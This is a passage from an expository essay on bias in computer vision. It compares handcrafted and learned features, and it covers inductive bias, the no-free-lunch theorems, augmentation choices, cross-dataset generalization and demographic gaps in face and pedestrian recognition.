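Their argument is stronger for some categories than for others. They accept that "apple" is reasonably uncontroversial, and labeling one requires no theory of human nature. Some collections can also be more biased than others, even if none has a neutral vantage point. Torralba and Efros agreed that a bias-free picture of the world makes little sense until someone specifies an observer and a task, since a bird and a person see different worlds. They then specified a task, detecting common objects in places where people usually go, and found that some collections served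 it much better than others. Such comparisons work when people can agree on the task, but with emotion or character, they often disagree about whether the task makes sense at all.

Smits and Wevers object that *Excavating AI* overstates how deliberate the politics were and underestimates how chaotic the process was. They also note that almost no system trained on ImageNet uses the categories for people that the essay criticises most. But an arbitrary choice, such as one made by flipping through a dictionary, is still a human choice and can affect a system as much as a deliberate one.

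### What "relocated" could mean

Relocating bias could mean that the same bias reappears at a new stage. For example, the designers of local binary patterns (LBP) wrote a formula that ignores overall brightness. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote no such formula for their 2012 network, but they randomly varied the colour and intensity of the light in their training images, reasoning that an object remains the same object when the lighting changes. Much the same assumption had moved from the features to the preprocessing, though in a weaker form, because augmentation only encourages a network to ignore the changes it is shown.

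It takes an experiment to prove that engineers' assumptions moved from formulas into preprocessing, because the human decisions made there may be unrelated to those assumptions. Researchers would train one network with brightness-altered images and another without them, then test both on pictures that differ only in brightness. If only the network trained without the altered images changed its answers, the assumption that brightness doesn't matter must have come from the alterations.

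"Relocated" could also mean that a different bias replaces the old one. A network might drop the LBP designers' assumption about brightness but pick up a preference for racing cars from its training images. To test this, researchers would need to train handcrafted and learned systems on the same images, then test both on pictures where the suspected shortcut no longer works. If one bias had replaced the other, the learned system should do worse than the handcrafted one on those pictures and better where the old formula fails. Neither Brooks nor Smits and Wevers made this comparison.

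The strongest version of this claim is that the total amount of bias stays the same. Testing this would require a common unit for measuring different biases, and there is no agreed one. Suppose a hypothetical handcrafted system misses 10% more cars from the side than from the front, and 2% more pedestrians with dark skin than with light skin. A learned system has gaps of 4% and 6%. The gaps add up to 12 for the handcrafted system and 10 for the learned one, so bias seems to have fallen. If the pedestrian gap counts three times as much, the totals are 16 and 22, and bias seems to have grown. Any real total would depend on the choice of weights in the same way.

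Even individual biases are hard to measure. Torralba and Efros explained that properly measuring a dataset's bias would require comparing it with the real visual world, but that world would have to be represented by another dataset, which could also be biased. For bias against groups of people, Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite a survey of more than 20 measures of fairness, many of them incompatible, so researchers have to choose partly by their own beliefs about what is fair. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, call "bias" an overloaded term and specify what each bias relates to, such as the source of an image or a person's gender. Adding up biases that relate to different things requires a further judgement about how much each one matters.

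### Bias that was already there

One objection to the claim that bias moved into data and labels is that handcrafted systems had data and labels too. Torralba and Efros found all their evidence before the 2012 breakthrough, using thumbnails and handcrafted features. JAFFE dates from 1998, and researchers had started four of Smits and Wevers's six collections by 2010. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) already described bias in object recognition datasets as well known. It proposed training a classifier with one set of weights common to all collections and a separate set for each collection's peculiarities.

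The reply is right that much of the bias in collections and labels was already there, so it cannot have moved there. The reply is weaker on preprocessing, where designers did sometimes put assumptions that they had once written into formulas. Old biases may also have gained influence, because a lopsided collection now shapes the features as well as the classifier, and other teams may reuse those features. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, describe benchmark datasets as infrastructure, so a flaw in one can affect everyone who builds on it.

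Greater influence doesn't necessarily mean worse results, because learned features may also be better at recognising a car from an unfamiliar angle. Researchers could compare how much each kind of system's performance drops when they change the training collection, using Torralba and Efros's results as a baseline for handcrafted features. But their car classifiers learned from 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, far too few to train a large network from scratch, and a network that had first learned its features from ImageNet would bring ImageNet's biases into the test as well. Researchers have since repeated Name That Dataset with deep networks and much larger collections, but a network that is better at recognising which collection an image came from doesn't necessarily use that information to detect cars.

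## The view that every learner needs built-in assumptions

According to a third view, deep learning could never have removed bias from computer vision, because a system without built-in assumptions cannot learn anything beyond the examples it has seen. People who hold this view use "bias" to mean these assumptions, known as inductive bias, and they ask which ones a system should have.

### Rules that fit the same examples

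Computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out the argument in 1980. In a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote, he called bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. Suppose a program records only whether a road sign is red and whether it has eight sides. Its examples are a red octagon labeled "stop" and a white square labeled "other". Four rules for labeling signs fit both examples.

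| Sign | "Red" | "Eight-sided" | "Red and eight-sided" | "Red or eight-sided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon (seen) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| White square (seen) | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| Red square (new) | Stop | Other | Other | Stop |
| White octagon (new) | Other | Stop | Other | Stop |

For each new sign, two rules give "stop" and two give "other", so the program can't decide by a vote. Even if it learns that the red square is not a stop sign, the two remaining rules give different answers for the white octagon. As long as the program allows every possible rule, the rules that fit its examples will split evenly on any sign it hasn't seen.

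An assumption lets the program choose between the rules. If the designer allows only rules that mention a single property, the red square rules out "red" and leaves "eight-sided", so the program can classify a white octagon without having seen one. Gordon and desJardins call such a limit on the available rules representational bias. The designer could instead keep all four rules and have the program try the shortest first, which would be procedural bias. Either assumption might be wrong, but without one the program could only repeat the labels it was given.

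### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved more general results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In one version, for questions with two possible answers, every learner is right about unseen examples half the time on average if all possible labellings count equally. With the two new road signs, whatever the program answers, it gets both right under one of the four possible labellings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, which averages to one sign out of two.

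The result applies even to learners nobody would use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine predicting each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction method makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three others, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the last. A method that predicts the opposite of whatever came before therefore does as well on average as one that predicts more of the same.

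But real images are far from arbitrary, and many researchers think this makes the theorems irrelevant. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) base this objection on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Of all strings of bits of a given length, at most about two in a million can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The theorems average over all possible labellings, so they average almost entirely over noise, from which nobody could learn.

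Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels, unlike random ones, can be compressed. They used convolutional networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They also turned tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks into pictures with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a preference for simple rules explained almost all of their success.

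Wolpert had already answered this kind of objection in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Wolpert wrote that the theorems are not an argument for counting all problems equally, and that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use. Wolpert made the second point about search algorithms, which look for the best of many solutions, but it also applies to the road signs. Someone can know that the world has some structure without knowing whether colour or shape identifies a stop sign.

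The disagreement is mostly about how specific the assumptions need to be. Goldblum and colleagues reject the idea that each problem needs its own specially designed learner, but a preference for simple rules is still an inductive bias, and it works because real data happen to suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to counting all possibilities equally, which they see as assuming that learning is impossible, but they accept that any procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias.

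This supports the third view, but it does not show that the assumptions must be human opinions about images. LeCun and Sutton wanted fewer, more general assumptions. A preference for simple rules, for example, does not require an opinion about how dogs differ from wolves.

Even so, such a general preference can determine which part of a picture a network uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks on collages that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Both parts predicted the label, but a standard network relied on the digits alone. On test collages where only the photograph predicted the label, it did no better than guessing.

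The researchers then replaced the step that turns negative sums into zero. They used a program to search for a new step that worked well on collages where only the photographs were informative. Networks with the new step used the photographs more, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Teney and colleagues think researchers settled on steps like the original one by trial and error, largely while trying to improve results on vision tasks. Nobody introduced that step to make networks prefer digits, so people can build an assumption into a system without holding it as an opinion. Changing the assumption on purpose also took human judgement, because the researchers had to decide which part of the collage should count.

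### What convolution assumes and transformers drop

Convolution uses small filters because its designers assumed that nearby pixels are related, and it shares weights across the image because they assumed that position doesn't matter. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights needed. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a layer that connected every pixel to every position in an output of the same size would need about 2.5 billion weights, while a 3 by 3 filter needs nine.

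The assumptions suit most photographs, but not every task. On a chest X-ray, the important finding can be which side the heart is on. A filter responds the same way on both sides, so later parts of the network have to recover the position.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images. The network cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second list, learned during training, for the patch's position. In a step called attention, it compares every patch with every other and updates each one with a weighted mixture of information from all of them.

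Training determines the attention weights, so a patch can draw on the opposite corner of the picture as easily as on its neighbour. At the start of training, the position numbers carry no information about which patches are next to each other. The designers still built in some assumptions by cutting the picture into squares and processing each patch with the same weights between the attention steps.

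The transformer needed many more images to make up for the assumptions it lacked. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was less accurate than comparable ResNets, a popular family of convolutional networks. They then trained both kinds of network on random samples from a Google collection of 303 million images. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used about as much computation, but with 90 million or more, the transformer did better.

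After training on the whole collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A very large ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54% and needed about four times as much computing. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

The result is good evidence that data can replace a designer's assumption, as LeCun and Sutton expected. But the trained transformer had learned much of what its designers left out. Patches close together ended up with similar position numbers, and parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches. The extra images had largely taught the network what the designers of convolution had already correctly assumed. People also had to collect those images, so any bias in the collection had more chance to affect the network.

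Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes convolution as a hard constraint and argues that designers should instead use soft preferences, which make some solutions more likely without ruling out others. He cites earlier work on data with rotational symmetry, such as molecules, whose properties don't change when they are rotated. Models with only a preference for this symmetry often did as well as models restricted to it, and did significantly better when the symmetry was only approximate. A wrong preference does less damage than a wrong constraint because enough data can override the preference.

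### Augmentation as a set of rules

Engineers can also put assumptions into the training images by altering them, which is called augmentation. Each augmentation is in effect a hand-written rule about what a network should ignore. Random cropping is meant to make the network ignore missing parts. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, is meant to make it ignore exact colours. Goldblum and colleagues list augmentation among the ways to build knowledge of a task into a model.

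Colour jitter, which shifts each picture's hue by a random amount, is useful for training a network to recognise cars, because cars come in many colours and appear under many kinds of light. It can hurt when the network must rely on colour, as when it learns to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones of the same shape. Red and green are 120 degrees apart on a standard colour wheel, so a large enough shift can make a ripe tomato look green.

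| Largest shift in either direction | Hues of ripe tomatoes | Hues of unripe tomatoes | Share of each kind in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | −10 to 10 | 110 to 130 | None |
| 90 degrees | −90 to 90 | 30 to 210 | One third |
| 180 degrees | Any | Any | All |

The smallest shift trains the network to tolerate slight differences in lighting, while the largest makes hue useless for judging ripeness, so the network must use another cue or guess. The photographs and labels are the same in all three cases, so one number chosen by an engineer determines whether the network can learn the task from hue.

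The importance of colour varies between fields. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that models for ordinary photographs relied mainly on shape, while models for medical images relied more on colour and models for remote sensing, such as satellite imagery, relied more on texture. Engineers who copy augmentations from one field to another may copy an assumption that no longer holds. The choice of augmentations matters even more in self-supervised learning, which has no labels to counteract its effect. Some augmentations can also hide traces that the camera leaves in an image.

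### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

Researchers disagree about what networks trained on ImageNet rely on and whether their design or their training is responsible. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) studied this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks tended to classify the images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. The experiment became the standard evidence that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

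Hermann and colleagues (2020) traced the preference for texture mainly to training. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary of that work, the preference came from training tasks and augmentations, and blurring and cropping mattered more than the network's architecture. A tight random crop of a cat may show only fur, so a network that has to label the crop "cat" must use texture. Engineers may crop images this way only to help the network cope with partly hidden objects, but the cropping also makes outlines less useful.

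Burgert and colleagues dispute both the original finding and its explanation. They point out that the borrowed textures also included colours and pieces of outline, so a network could choose the "texture" category without relying on texture. The textures also covered the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the image than the shape did. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

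Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They smoothed images to reduce texture, turned them grey to remove colour, and cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape. A 3 by 3 grid broke up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of words rather than silhouettes.

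A ResNet with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy on the smoothed images and 83% on the 3 by 3 shuffles. On the 6 by 6 shuffles it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The difference between texture and shape is less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers found that smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. The network may have coped with smoothing partly because so much texture remained. The two experiments also test different things, since a network could follow texture when texture and shape conflict but still do well without texture when the shape is intact.

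Researchers agree more widely that training affects what a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues also tested a publicly available network with the same ResNet design but a more modern training procedure, and it kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffles instead of 28%. They suggest that better augmentation, longer training and stronger regularisation (methods that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely) probably helped. Architecture may still matter, because several other designs depended heavily on local shape even with modern training. In either case, people's choices affected which features the network learned, even though they wrote no formula for shape or texture.

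### Filter size and differences between groups

If architecture affects what a network relies on, it might also affect some groups of people more than others. Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female, using FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from different racial groups, and UTKFace, which is less balanced. The networks differed only in the width of their first-layer filters, which ranged from 3 to 11 pixels. The researchers trained three networks for each width to reduce the influence of chance.

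On ordinary test photographs, filter size made no significant difference to accuracy. Liang and colleagues then altered the photographs. In one test, a program searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the network's answer. Networks with wider filters were generally harder to fool, since they needed larger changes. But for every filter size, smaller changes were enough for Black faces than for faces of other groups. Filter size also made more difference for Black and Indian faces than for the rest.

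Smaller filters made the networks rely more on fine detail, and how much they used varied between groups. In a second test, the researchers strengthened patterns of particular sizes in the photographs, from broad patches to fine detail. The effect of filter size on the error rate again differed between groups, especially for the broadest patterns they analysed.

These results suggest that unequal numbers of training photographs don't explain every difference between groups. An engineer can choose a filter size without thinking about race and still affect how likely a network is to make mistakes about different groups. But even when each group has the same number of people, their photographs can differ in lighting, sharpness or pose, so the data could still have contributed.

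The practical importance of the effect is also unclear. The size of the change needed to make a network misclassify an image is not an error rate, so a difference between groups in that size isn't a demographic gap in the usual sense. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that neither of their alterations corresponds to a real phenomenon and suggested testing fog, motion blur and camera noise next. Their experiment shows that architecture can affect groups differently under artificial conditions, but not that changing the filters would have made the classifier fairer on ordinary photographs.

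### Adding human visual biases on purpose

If every learner needs assumptions, some human biases might be worth adding. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues tried to extract people's ideas of what objects look like and give them to a vision system. They generated 150,000 random lists of numbers, treated each list as the features of an image, and used a program to turn it into a picture. The pictures were noise, but the researchers asked online workers which ones looked like a car. They averaged the features of the pictures that workers chose and subtracted the average of the rest. When they turned the result into a picture, it looked like a blurry vehicle on a dark road.

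This template could find cars in real photographs without any labelled examples of cars. Using features from a convolutional network, it had an average precision of 27.5 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 7.3 for chance. The network had learned those features from real photographs in ImageNet, but templates built on HOG also did better than chance for most objects.

Vondrick and colleagues next combined the templates with ordinary training by requiring the classifier's weights to point within about 30 degrees of the template. This helped most when there were very few training examples.

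| Object | One example, without template | One example, with template | Five examples, without template | Five examples, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 11.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
| Person | 55.2 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Fire hydrant | 1.7 | 7.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Television | 38.6 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 |

With one example, most of the improvement for cars came from the template, which had an average precision of 27.5 on its own. With five examples, the real photographs contributed much more. Similarly, but on a far larger scale, convolution's assumptions help most when training images are scarce.

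The template also reduced the effect of dataset bias. Vondrick and colleagues trained a car classifier on Caltech 101 and tested it on PASCAL VOC. Torralba and Efros had found a large drop in performance between these two datasets when using HOG. Adding the template improved the score at every training set size, sometimes by more than five points. Here a human bias made the classifier less dependent on the peculiarities of one dataset, probably because people had formed their ideas of a car from many more sources.

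Not all the biases were helpful. The template for bottles favoured blue objects and did barely better than chance. People's ideas also varied between countries. For sports balls, workers in India produced a red template and workers in the United States an orange or brown one. Vondrick and colleagues suggested that the Indian workers were thinking of cricket balls and the Americans of basketballs or American footballs.

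## Handcrafted and learned features tested side by side

Testing handcrafted and learned features on the same images is the most direct way to find out whether learning the features removes a bias, but few researchers have done it. The comparisons are never quite even, because learned features usually come with more training images, more adjustable weights, or both.

### Deep features on unfamiliar photographs

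Some researchers hoped that deep networks would overcome dataset bias without special effort. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took the kind of network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, trained it on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used its later layers' outputs as features for other tasks. They wanted to see whether these features "could undo the domain bias by capturing the real semantic information" in pictures from other sources.

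The main test in the DeCAF paper used Office, a set of object photographs from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each source and tested them on webcam photographs. Some classifiers used DeCAF features, and the rest used SURF, a handcrafted relative of SIFT.

| Training images | Correct with SURF | Correct with DeCAF |
|---|---|---|
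| Amazon product pictures | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| SLR photographs | 38.8% | 91.5% |
| A small number of webcam photographs | 51.1% | 78.3% |

Training on Amazon's pictures instead of webcam photographs lowered the SURF classifier's accuracy by 40 points and the DeCAF classifier's by 26. The DeCAF classifier did better when trained on SLR photographs than on webcam photographs, probably because there were so few webcam examples to train on. Donahue and colleagues called the shift between the two cameras "largely non-existent" with their features.

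This is good evidence that learned features can remove one kind of capture bias, since both cameras photographed objects in an office and differed mainly in image quality. But the network had already learned from more than a million labelled photographs taken with many cameras, while SURF is a fixed formula. Donahue and colleagues also tested the same network with random weights, and it recognised objects about as well as traditional handcrafted features did. The improvement therefore came from training on a large collection rather than from the assumptions people had built into the network's design.

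### The same cows in other collections

In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues thought earlier tests were too limited to settle the matter, and compared DeCAF with SIFT on 12 collections. For SIFT, they assigned each local measurement to one of 1,000 typical patterns and counted how often each pattern appeared in each image.

The first test was Name That Dataset, in which a linear classifier trained on up to 1,000 images from each collection had to identify which collection a picture came from. It did much better with DeCAF features than with SIFT. The test was then repeated with 40 categories that four of the collections shared, so that a picture's subject would not give away its source, and DeCAF again did better. The SIFT classifier mistook some ImageNet pictures with white backgrounds and standard poses for Caltech 256 pictures, which often look like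 that, while the DeCAF classifier identified them correctly.

The learned features contained more information about which collection a picture came from. To find out whether this made them worse at recognising objects in other collections, Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers for cars and cows on one collection and tested them on others. Each cow classifier was trained on 30 pictures with cows and 1,000 without, then tested on 18 with cows and 1,000 without. They averaged the results over ten random selections of images.

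The table gives average precision for three of these classifiers. ETH80 contains laboratory photographs of toys, and MSRCORID is a Microsoft collection in which most pictures show a single object. The other test collections, PASCAL VOC and SUN, mostly show whole scenes.

| Classifier | Features | Own collection | Mean of the other three | Gap in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, trained on ETH80 | SIFT | 29.8 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 92.6% |
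| Cow, trained on ETH80 | DeCAF | 91.9 | 5.6 | 86.3 | 93.9% |
| Cow, trained on MSRCORID | SIFT | 52.6 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 82.0% |
| Cow, trained on MSRCORID | DeCAF | 97.2 | 23.3 | 73.9 | 76.0% |
| Car, trained on ETH80 | SIFT | 98.5 | 16.3 | 82.2 | 83.4% |
| Car, trained on ETH80 | DeCAF | 100.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 53.5% |

For the ETH80 cow classifier, DeCAF raised the score on every collection, but the gap between its scores on toy cows and on other cows tripled. Outside its own collection, the SIFT classifier scored 2.2, barely above the score of about 2 expected from ranking the test pictures at random, since fewer than 2% of them contained cows. The DeCAF classifier did somewhat better than chance. Its main danger is that a developer who tested it only on ETH80 would see a score of 91.9 and think the problem nearly solved.

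The ETH80 car classifier improved much more on other collections, and its relative drop shrank from 83.4% to 53.5%. Most of that improvement came from MSRCORID, where its score rose from about 25 to 93.5. It reached only 27.3 on PASCAL VOC and 18.7 on SUN. With learned features, training on toy cars helped the classifier find cars in other simple pictures but helped much less in busy streets. Tommasi and colleagues suggested that cows are harder than cars because cows vary more and change shape as they move.

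DeCAF did not always beat SIFT. A cow classifier trained on SUN scored 12.5 on ETH80 with SIFT and 10.7 with DeCAF. For cars, one version of the DeCAF features scored 15.6 against SIFT's 26.8, even though the training and test pictures both came from SUN. Scene collections are awkward for this kind of test because a picture labelled "person" may also contain a car, and a classifier that finds the car is marked wrong.

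### Gaps in points and relative gaps

The MSRCORID rows show why people can read the same experiment in opposite ways. With DeCAF, the cow classifier's relative drop fell from 82.0% to 76.0%, so it kept a larger share of its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. But the gap between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures grew from 43 to 74 points.

The 40-category test gave the same mixed result. Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers on Caltech 256, ImageNet and SUN and tested each one on all three collections. For every training collection, accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on the other two collections with DeCAF than with handcrafted features, but by more percentage points. With handcrafted features, the Caltech 256 classifier was correct on 25.2% of its own collection and 12.2% of the other two, a relative drop of 51.5% and a gap of 13 points. With DeCAF, it was correct on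 73.2% and 38.1%, a relative drop of 47.9% and a gap of 35 points. ImageNet was not a neutral choice for this test, because DeCAF had been trained on its pictures.

Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on points:

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own score − mean of other scores)/100)).

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* measures bias by the gap between a classifier's score on its own collection and its average score on others. The measure is 0.5 when there is no gap and rises as the gap grows. For the ETH80 cow classifier, it was 0.57 with SIFT features and 0.70 with DeCAF features. The paper objects to using the relative drop because that treats a fall from 100 to 25 like a fall from 25 to about 6, although the first classifier was far better to start with. But the paper's own measure favors weak classifiers, since one that scores 10 on its own collection can't lose more than 10 points elsewhere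 and will always seem nearly free of bias.

DeCAF usually scored better on unfamiliar pictures, which is what matters to someone installing a cow detector on a new farm. But the gap in points between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which shows how far a test on familiar pictures can mislead, was often larger with DeCAF.

Tommasi and colleagues also checked for negative-set bias by taking the "not cow" test pictures from the collection used for training. With DeCAF, the MSRCORID classifier's relative drop shrank from 76.0% to 38.5%, so unfamiliar pictures without cows had caused much of the original drop. The ETH80 classifier's drop barely changed, from 93.9% to 93.2%, which suggests that it failed to recognise the other collections' cows. They concluded that negative-set bias persists whatever features a system uses, because no feature can make up for things missing from the training pictures.

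Some older remedies for dataset bias stopped working with learned features. Khosla and colleagues' method, which separates what collections have in common from what is peculiar to each, usually helped classifiers that used SIFT, but with DeCAF, pooling all the training pictures tended to work better. Tommasi and colleagues thought this happened because the learned features describe each collection in more detail, which leaves less in common between them. Their Name That Dataset results fit that explanation, but they did not test it by removing the information about the source and checking whether the classifiers improved.

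### Newer networks

The features that Tommasi and colleagues tested are now more than ten years old, and later networks have learned from far more images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested a decade of models on new images meant to resemble ImageNet's original test set. It included Fisher vectors, a method that summarises handcrafted measurements, to see whether it followed the same trends as convolutional networks. Every model lost a lot of accuracy, whether its features were handcrafted or learned, and the best network fell from 83% to 72%.

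More recent tests compare learned features only with each other. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, to identify diseases in photographs of rice leaves. The researchers kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output. They scored the classifier by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its disease labels that were right with the share of diseased leaves it found.

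| Features | Same collection | Different collection | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.721 | 0.451 | 37% |
| Convolutional networks | 0.719 | 0.436 | 39% |

The transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images and was trained on different pictures, but it lost almost as much as the convolutional networks, so convolution is an unlikely cause. The researchers infer that the losses came from differences in how people photographed the leaves and in how common each disease was. Their results don't separate these two effects, and scores varied widely between the 18 pairs of collections, with a standard deviation of 0.198 for DINOv2.

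CLIP, an image-text model trained on pictures and captions from the web, at first seemed to cope much better with unfamiliar kinds of image. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes earlier work in which CLIP's performance fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models, and takes this as evidence that CLIP had relied on the mix of photographs and other kinds of picture in its training data. If that is right, CLIP seemed to handle unfamiliar images well partly because it had already seen similar ones.

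### Six face matchers and eight groups of people

Gaps between groups of people raise the same question about measurement. Klare and colleagues tested their six face matchers on pairs of police photographs. They set each matcher to wrongly accept 0.1% of the pairs showing different people, then reported its true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs it correctly accepted. The table gives these rates in per cent. Gabor features are a handcrafted method that measures how strongly each part of a face resembles striped patterns of various widths and angles. 4SF is the matcher the researchers trained themselves.

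| Matcher | Women | Men | Black | White | Hispanic | Age 18–30 | Age 30–50 | Age 50–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial A | 89.5 | 94.4 | 88.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Commercial B | 81.6 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 87.5 |
| Commercial C | 70.3 | 80.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| LBP, untrained | 54.4 | 74.0 | 65.3 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
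| Gabor, untrained | 56.0 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| 4SF, trained equally on each group | 73.0 | 86.2 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 83.6 |

All six matchers did worst on the same three groups, but by different margins. LBP missed 45.6% of women's matching pairs and 26.0% of men's, a gap of 19.6 points. The best commercial system missed 10.5% and 5.6%, a gap of only 4.9 points. It made far fewer mistakes overall, but the ratio of women's to men's miss rates was almost the same, at 1.9 compared with 1.8 for LBP.

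The best commercial system compared less favorably with LBP on race. It missed twice as many pairs for Black people as for White people, while LBP missed 1.2 times as many. The commercial system made fewer errors than LBP for both groups, but the reduction was proportionally larger for White people. The companies did not disclose how their systems worked, so training data, different features and other design choices could all have contributed to the wider gap.

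This experiment mainly compares handcrafted features with and without some learning on top, and does not test deep learning. 4SF applies older statistical methods to LBP codes to learn which combinations tell people apart. Klare and colleagues presumed that the commercial systems also began with features like LBP or Gabor.

It does show how much that learning can change a gap. The next table gives 4SF's true accept rates for Black and White people after training on different groups.

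| 4SF trained on | Black people | White people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |
| White people only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Hispanic people only | 74.5% | 80.2% | 5.7 |
| All three groups equally | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |

Each row used the same formula, photographs and test, so the choice of training faces alone moved the gap from 9.1 points to 0.8. The gap between men and women changed less, from 17.3 points after training only on men to 13.5 after training only on women and 13.2 after training on both.

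In this experiment, the results for Hispanic people are hard to trust when 4SF was trained on only one racial or ethnic group. Those versions recognised only about 60% of Hispanic people, compared with 73.5% for untrained LBP and 86.3% for 4SF trained on all three groups. Klare and colleagues blamed the small Hispanic training set of 1,384 people, but that can't explain why versions trained on nearly 8,000 Black or White people did just as badly.

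### Were some faces inherently harder to recognise?

Klare and colleagues concluded that women, Black people and young adults are inherently harder to recognise. In slides from March 2012, they wrote that women "appear to be intrinsically more difficult to match". Their conclusion depends on the features and the photographs suiting all faces equally well.

The results for Black people count against the strong version of the claim, because a different choice of training faces almost closed the gap. Most of that gap therefore cannot be a fixed property of the faces. White people still scored slightly higher even when 4SF was trained only on Black people's faces, so some of the difference may have another cause.

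The case is stronger for women, because training on women did not help. Klare and colleagues also ruled out face size as an explanation. The average distance between the pupils was 108 pixels for women and 110 for men, much too similar to account for such a large gap. They found that 4SF tended to give two photographs of the same woman a lower similarity score than two photographs of the same man. Changes in women's make-up from one picture to the next could explain this.

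But they did not record who was wearing make-up. And "less alike" means less alike in measurements based on LBP codes, when the question was whether those codes suited women's faces. A formula too sensitive to hairstyles or make-up would produce the same result, even if a person could match the photographs easily.

The agreement between the six matchers is also less impressive than it seems. LBP, Gabor and 4SF all used a program from Cognitec to find the eyes, and Cognitec also made one of the three commercial matchers in the test. If the program located the eyes less accurately on some faces, LBP, Gabor and 4SF would all perform worse on those faces. And if the commercial systems started from similar handcrafted features, as Klare and colleagues presumed, a weakness in those features could affect all six matchers.

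The sheriff's office used three-point lighting and a plain grey background, but nobody knows which cameras it used before 2001. Standard conditions make photographs comparable, but they may not record everyone equally well, because an exposure that suits light skin can lose detail in dark skin. A better test would be to photograph the same people with different lighting, exposure and make-up, then compare several kinds of features on those photographs. Deep face recognition is still more accurate for some demographic groups than others, and *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (2022) notes that researchers have rarely looked for causes other than the under-representation of some groups in the data.

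### Children in the street

Pedestrian detection allows a more direct comparison because researchers have tested both kinds of detector on the same pictures. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) examined the published results of 33 detectors on the INRIA collection, which the designers of HOG assembled in 2005. Brandão marked each person in the test pictures as a child or an adult and compared how often the detectors missed each group.

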